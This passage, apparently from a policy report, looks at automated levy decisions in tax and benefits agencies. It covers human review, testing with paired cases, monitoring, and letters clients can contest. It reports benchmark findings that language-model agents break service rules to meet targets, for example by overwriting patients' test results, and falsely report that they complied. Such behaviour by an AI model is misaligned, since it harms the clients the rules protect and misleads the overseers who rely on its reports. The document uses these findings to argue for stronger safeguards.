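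Past decisions can also help estimate the weight on harm. If experienced staff usually levied clients like A and B but spared those like C, they were acting as if the weight lay between 0.375 and 0.75. But if they levied C and spared B, no weight fits their decisions, and the reason may be a missing warrant. Past decisions also reflect staff shortages and prejudice, so a weight based on them could preserve both.

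Clients know most about the harm, but they have an interest in how the agency measures it. Some may exaggerate their difficulties once they learn that hardship prevents a levy. The usual response is to demand proof, which can exclude the people who most need protection. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* describes applicants who would benefit from a programme but miss out because qualifying is too burdensome. A debtor who is too ill to get a doctor's letter would be in a similar position.

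An agency can use the method without settling on an exact weight for harm, by running the model at several weights and seeing whose recommendation changes. Between 0.3 and 1, A always gets a levy and D never does, so disagreement about the weight within that range affects only B and C. An official could look at those two cases individually.

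## Checks by caseworkers, testers and auditors

Sending a doubtful case to an official protects the client only if the official is willing and able to reject the model's recommendation. Officials have ignored advice from software in some settings and followed it too readily in others.

### The Swiss caseworkers who ignored the advice

In 2005, the Swiss government tested software that recommended programmes for unemployed people. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes the randomised trial, which took place in 21 employment offices. The researchers gave 146 caseworkers access to the recommendations and withheld them from another 137. Together, they advised 35,390 jobseekers.

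For each jobseeker, the software predicted how many of the next 12 months the person would spend in stable work under each of six to eight options, including no programme for now. It showed the best options in green and the worst in red. Caseworkers could choose any option.

Caseworkers with access to the predictions opened them for only 37% of jobseekers, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. Within 90 days, 12% of jobseekers had received the top-ranked option and 29% had received one from the best group. The researchers also calculated what the software would have recommended to clients of the other caseworkers, and found that the same shares, 12% and 29%, had received those options. Picking at random would have matched the top recommendation about as often.

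Behncke and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers trusted their own judgement more, or feared that the software would later restrict their freedom. They may also have disagreed with its goal of maximising employment. In a survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main aim for people with few qualifications was to improve the client's personal situation.

The trial is two decades old and didn't involve levies or sanctions. The effect of ignoring the software also depends on what happens by default. Swiss caseworkers who ignored it carried on as before, but if an agency issues every recommended levy unless somebody objects, officials who ignore the software let every levy through.

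### Following advice too readily

People who use automated systems often rely on them too much and discount information that contradicts them, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that this bias persists with new AI tools and that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

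Officials may also follow a system because their employer makes it hard to overrule. The Swedish Public Employment Service uses software to decide who gets a place on a support programme, and tells caseworkers to follow the software's decisions in most cases. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, an analysis of the service's letters to jobseekers, explains that a caseworker who wants to overrule a refusal must contact a special working group. Some caseworkers are reluctant to try because the group rarely agrees.

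A randomised trial in child protection had more encouraging results. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested an algorithm that helped workers decide which cases to investigate, with a sample of 4,681. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions, and the researchers estimate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. The trial is good evidence that officials can use a prediction well, but weaker evidence that they would resist a model that recommends the same tough action for every client.

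### What a reviewer needs

Checking every decision gives an agency the most control, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and an official works 1,600 hours a year, reviewing the Australian Taxation Office's 85,078 tougher actions in 2024–25 would take about 18 full-time officials. If a model recommended a levy for all 1.3 million small businesses with tax debts, the same 18 people would have 80 seconds for each, so a blanket recommendation would also overwhelm the officials who are supposed to catch it.

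Reviewers need the authority to refuse a levy themselves, and refusing should take no more paperwork than approving. Otherwise, an agency may struggle to show the meaningful human involvement that some data protection laws require.

Officials who check the model's recommendations need facts that the model lacks, such as an illness or a lost job, which they may learn about by phoning the client. If they see only the model's inputs, they can do little more than repeat its calculation.

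An agency shouldn't reward reviewers for agreeing with the model. Behncke and colleagues proposed bonuses for caseworkers who followed the software during a pilot, because nobody can measure whether advice works if caseworkers ignore it. Such a bonus makes sense in a trial of computer courses, but here it would pay officials to approve levies. Personal targets for debt recovered have a similar effect, because each levy an official refuses lowers their results.

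An agency can test its reviewers by adding fictional cases in which a levy would clearly break the rules. If the reviewers approve most of these cases, their review is not working as a check.

### Counting recommendations before launch

An agency can detect a blanket recommendation before any client is at risk by running the model on existing case files and calculating the share of clients for whom it recommends each action. This calculation requires no outcome data, so the hidden reasons behind collectors' past choices can't distort it.

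Suppose an agency tests two models on 1,000 cases. It knows that 100 of the clients are vulnerable. Of the other 900 clients, 300 have plenty of money in the bank.

| Clients | Recovered by a payment plan | Recovered by a levy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 with money | 45% | 75% |
| 600 with little money | 40% | 45% |
| 100 vulnerable | 20% | 30% |

Model 1 recommends a levy for everyone. Model 2 recommends a levy only for the 300 clients with money, and a payment plan for the rest. The agency currently levies 98 clients with money and two vulnerable clients, and puts everyone else on a payment plan.

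| | Current practice | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recovery | 42% | 52.5% | 48.5% |
| Share of all clients levied | 10% | 100% | 30% |
| Share of vulnerable clients levied | 2% | 100% | 0% |

A manager who looked only at average recovery would choose Model 1. The other two rows show that it recommends a levy for every client, and that its 700 extra levies raise average recovery by only four percentage points.

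A model that recommended levies for 100 of these clients would match current practice even if 60 of them were vulnerable, so checking the overall share isn't enough. If a model recommends no levies in a test of 50 vulnerable clients, it could still recommend them for about 6% of all vulnerable clients. An agency should therefore test the model on every client it knows to be vulnerable, rather than on a small sample.

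It helps to count both with and without the action mask. The first count shows what clients would get, and the second shows how much harm the mask prevents, which could reach clients if a rule is missing or a record is wrong.

Testers can also use paired cases, in which they copy a client's file and add one sign of vulnerability, such as a recent hospital stay, leaving everything else unchanged. If the model still recommends a levy in 190 of 200 such pairs, the hospital stay has almost no effect on its recommendations. Ling, Han and Wang (2026) use a similar comparison in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* to look for discrimination, such as by checking whether a hiring agent offers a woman less than a man with the same profile. A changed recommendation is a bad sign in their test, but an agency usually wants the recommendation to change when a client is vulnerable.

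Testers should put the sign in different places, such as a database field, a caseworker's note or a letter from the client, because a model may read only one of them. They should also write cases from the current law instead of the agency's guides. A case based on the amended Australian law might have exposed the unlawful payment cancellations that both agencies' quality checks missed.

### Language models with a target to meet

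Some agencies are exploring large language models, which can read case notes and talk to clients. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Habib and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian child welfare agency to see whether such models could track the progress of cases.

Other researchers have language models negotiate with debtors. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) scores the debtor's predicted financial health as well as the money recovered. *Everyone is unique* (2026) trains a negotiator for long-term recovery and "user experience". Scoring user experience protects debtors less than scoring their financial health, because a debtor can have a pleasant conversation and still agree to pay more than she can afford.

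An agency can give a language model its target and its service rules in plain words, such as "recover 60% of these debts" and "do not levy anyone in hospital". A model acting as an agent, with access to the agency's software, may break a rule to meet the target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) and a study by Ling and colleagues are three recent benchmarks that test for this kind of conflict.

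| Benchmark | What conflicts with the rule | Size | Share of runs or actions that broke it | Newest models include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A performance target | 40 scenarios, 12 models | 0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 62.8% (Grok 4.20) | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Ling and colleagues | A financial goal, with nobody asking for a violation | 258 of 828 cases, 8 models | 10.1% (GLM-5) to 29.5% (Qwen2.5-7B) | GPT-5.4, GLM-5 |
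| Lee and colleagues | An instruction to finish the task, with the rule in an internal document | 97 scenarios, 12 open models | 1.0% (GLM 5.3) to 89.7% (gpt-oss-120b) | GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model treated the other 25 patients' test results as data errors and overwrote them. An agent with a levy target could overwrite a record that protects a client in the same way.

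Testing whether a model refuses when asked to break a rule isn't enough. All eight models in Ling and colleagues' study refused when a user asked them to exceed a limit on risky investments. But when given only a target for returns, two of them exceeded the limit in more than 90% of cases.

The researchers also ran 30-period simulations, raising the target every ten periods. All eight models obeyed the investment limit in the first ten periods. Once the target was too high to reach within the limit, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%, and GPT-5.4 broke the limit every time. When the target stayed the same, no model broke the limit. In a similar test with wages, GPT-5.4 and two other models never paid less than the legal minimum, however low the cost target went. An agency that raises its recovery target each year should therefore repeat its tests at the new level, and at a level nobody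 could reach lawfully.

Where the agency puts a rule also matters. Lee and colleagues told AI agents to keep working until the task was complete. The agents broke a rule in 8.5% of runs when the user had stated it, and in 43.6% when the same rule was in an internal document. They had nearly always opened the passage containing the rule before breaking it. Most service rules are in manuals, so an agency should at least repeat the important ones in its instructions to the model.

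Enforcing the rule in software is safer. *Concordat* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had to get the customer's confirmation before making a change. Under pressure from customers, an ordinary agent based on Anthropic's Haiku model broke this rule in 29 of 128 runs, while an agent with software enforcement never did. The benchmark's success score did not detect these violations. In 13 runs, only the ordinary agent passed, and in 11 of these the agent with software enforcement repeatedly refused and then transferred the customer to a person. An agency that judged the two agents by tasks completed could easily pick the one that breaks the rule.

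Newer models resist some kinds of pressure well. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, report that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and two other leading models passed at least 93% of tests in which a teammate pushed for an unsafe shortcut. But the models sometimes gave way in larger teams, and pressure from a colleague is different from pressure to meet a numerical target. Li and colleagues found that newer models had lower violation rates in five model families but higher rates in four, including a rise from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5.

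People break rules under pressure too. In *GAIN* (2026), human compliance with norms fell from 71.8% without pressure to between 42% and 52% with it. Under pressure, GPT-5 passed the decision to a person in 54–72% of cases. This is a good response, provided that the agency has enough staff to make those decisions.

An agency can't use these benchmarks to estimate how often its own system would break a rule, because the researchers deliberately built conflicts into them and none of the three main benchmarks is set in a tax or benefits office. But such conflicts are realistic, since a recovery target may be impossible to meet without taking money from people who have little. Agencies could write their own tests with real service rules, fictional clients and an unreachable target.

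Those tests should include several agents working on one client. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe customer-service agents that each pay a customer a permitted amount but together exceed the company's limit. Two agents collecting different debts could each take a permitted sum from the same person and leave her without enough for rent.

### Monitoring after launch

The agency should keep tracking each action's share of cases once the model is in use, and break the figures down by office, because national totals can hide overuse in one office. When the Adelaide tax office overused garnishee notices, the national total was unusually low.

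Many agencies will also track how often officials override the model, but this figure is hard to interpret. A rate near zero could mean that the recommendations are good or that nobody is checking them. Suppose officials reject 100 of 10,000 recommended levies. A separate team rechecks a random 200 of the 9,900 approved levies, phones the clients, and finds that 20 should not go ahead. That suggests about 990 of the approvals were mistakes, roughly ten times the number of levies officials rejected.

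Complaints and appeals miss many mistakes. If 100 of 10,000 levied clients appeal and 40 win, 40% of appeals succeed, but only 0.4% of levies are overturned. The true share of wrongful levies could be much higher, because people who are ill or struggle with official letters are among the least likely to appeal. Successful appeals still help identify particular faults. If several concern hospital stays, for instance, the agency can add a rule to the mask.

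Auditors should check the log of what a language-model agent did, not just the agent's own report. In Zhang, Yan and colleagues' *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had deleted a user's eligible emails when it had deleted none. The study found few misleading reports from GPT-6 Astra and none from Claude Opus 5. Lee and colleagues sampled runs in which their agents had broken a rule, and in 12 of the 20 runs by Gemma 4 26B, the model falsely reported that it had complied.

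The agency should repeat its checks whenever it changes a target, a rule or the model. In Ling and colleagues' simulations, most models went from full compliance to almost none as soon as the target became too high. Staff using a chart to track gradual change would notice such a drop only after the harm had begun.

### Letters that a client can contest

Clients can correct some mistakes themselves if they know what the agency based its recommendation on. The Swedish employment service's letters show how an explanation can fail to help. The service's software estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. It uses this estimate and the length of unemployment to classify the person as too near the job market, suitable for the programme or too far from the job market. The service offers places only to people in the middle category.

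The letter lists four factors behind the result, such as age and city of residence, but not their values or whether each raised or lowered the jobseeker's estimated chance of finding work. A jobseeker can't tell whether the service has the wrong city on file. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* gives the example of a 50-year-old whom the software classifies as too near to the job market after two weeks of unemployment. The letter may list her age as a reason, even though her age counted against that result by lowering her estimated chance of finding work.

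The letters also leave out the cut-offs between the categories, which the service adjusts partly to control how many people join. Someone could therefore miss out because the service moved a cut-off, yet receive a letter that mentions only her own circumstances. People who are refused get written reasons only if they ask for them.

The study contrasts this with a letter from Sweden's Social Insurance Agency about a cut in sickness benefit. The letter explains that the recipient had worked 24 hours a week for more than three months, which the agency took as a sign that her ability to work had improved. She can reply that the hours are wrong, or that working them doesn't mean she has recovered. The study suggests that the employment service give a person's score and the range that qualifies, such as a need for support of 4 when the programme accepts people from 3 to 7.

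In a letter about a proposed levy, the agency could state the size of the debt, the dates of the letters that went unanswered, the bank balance it believes the client has and that it has no record of illness or hardship. The client might reply that the letters went to an old address, that the balance is next week's rent or that she has been in hospital. She needs the letter early enough to answer before the levy, and a client too ill to open it needs a phone call or a visit.
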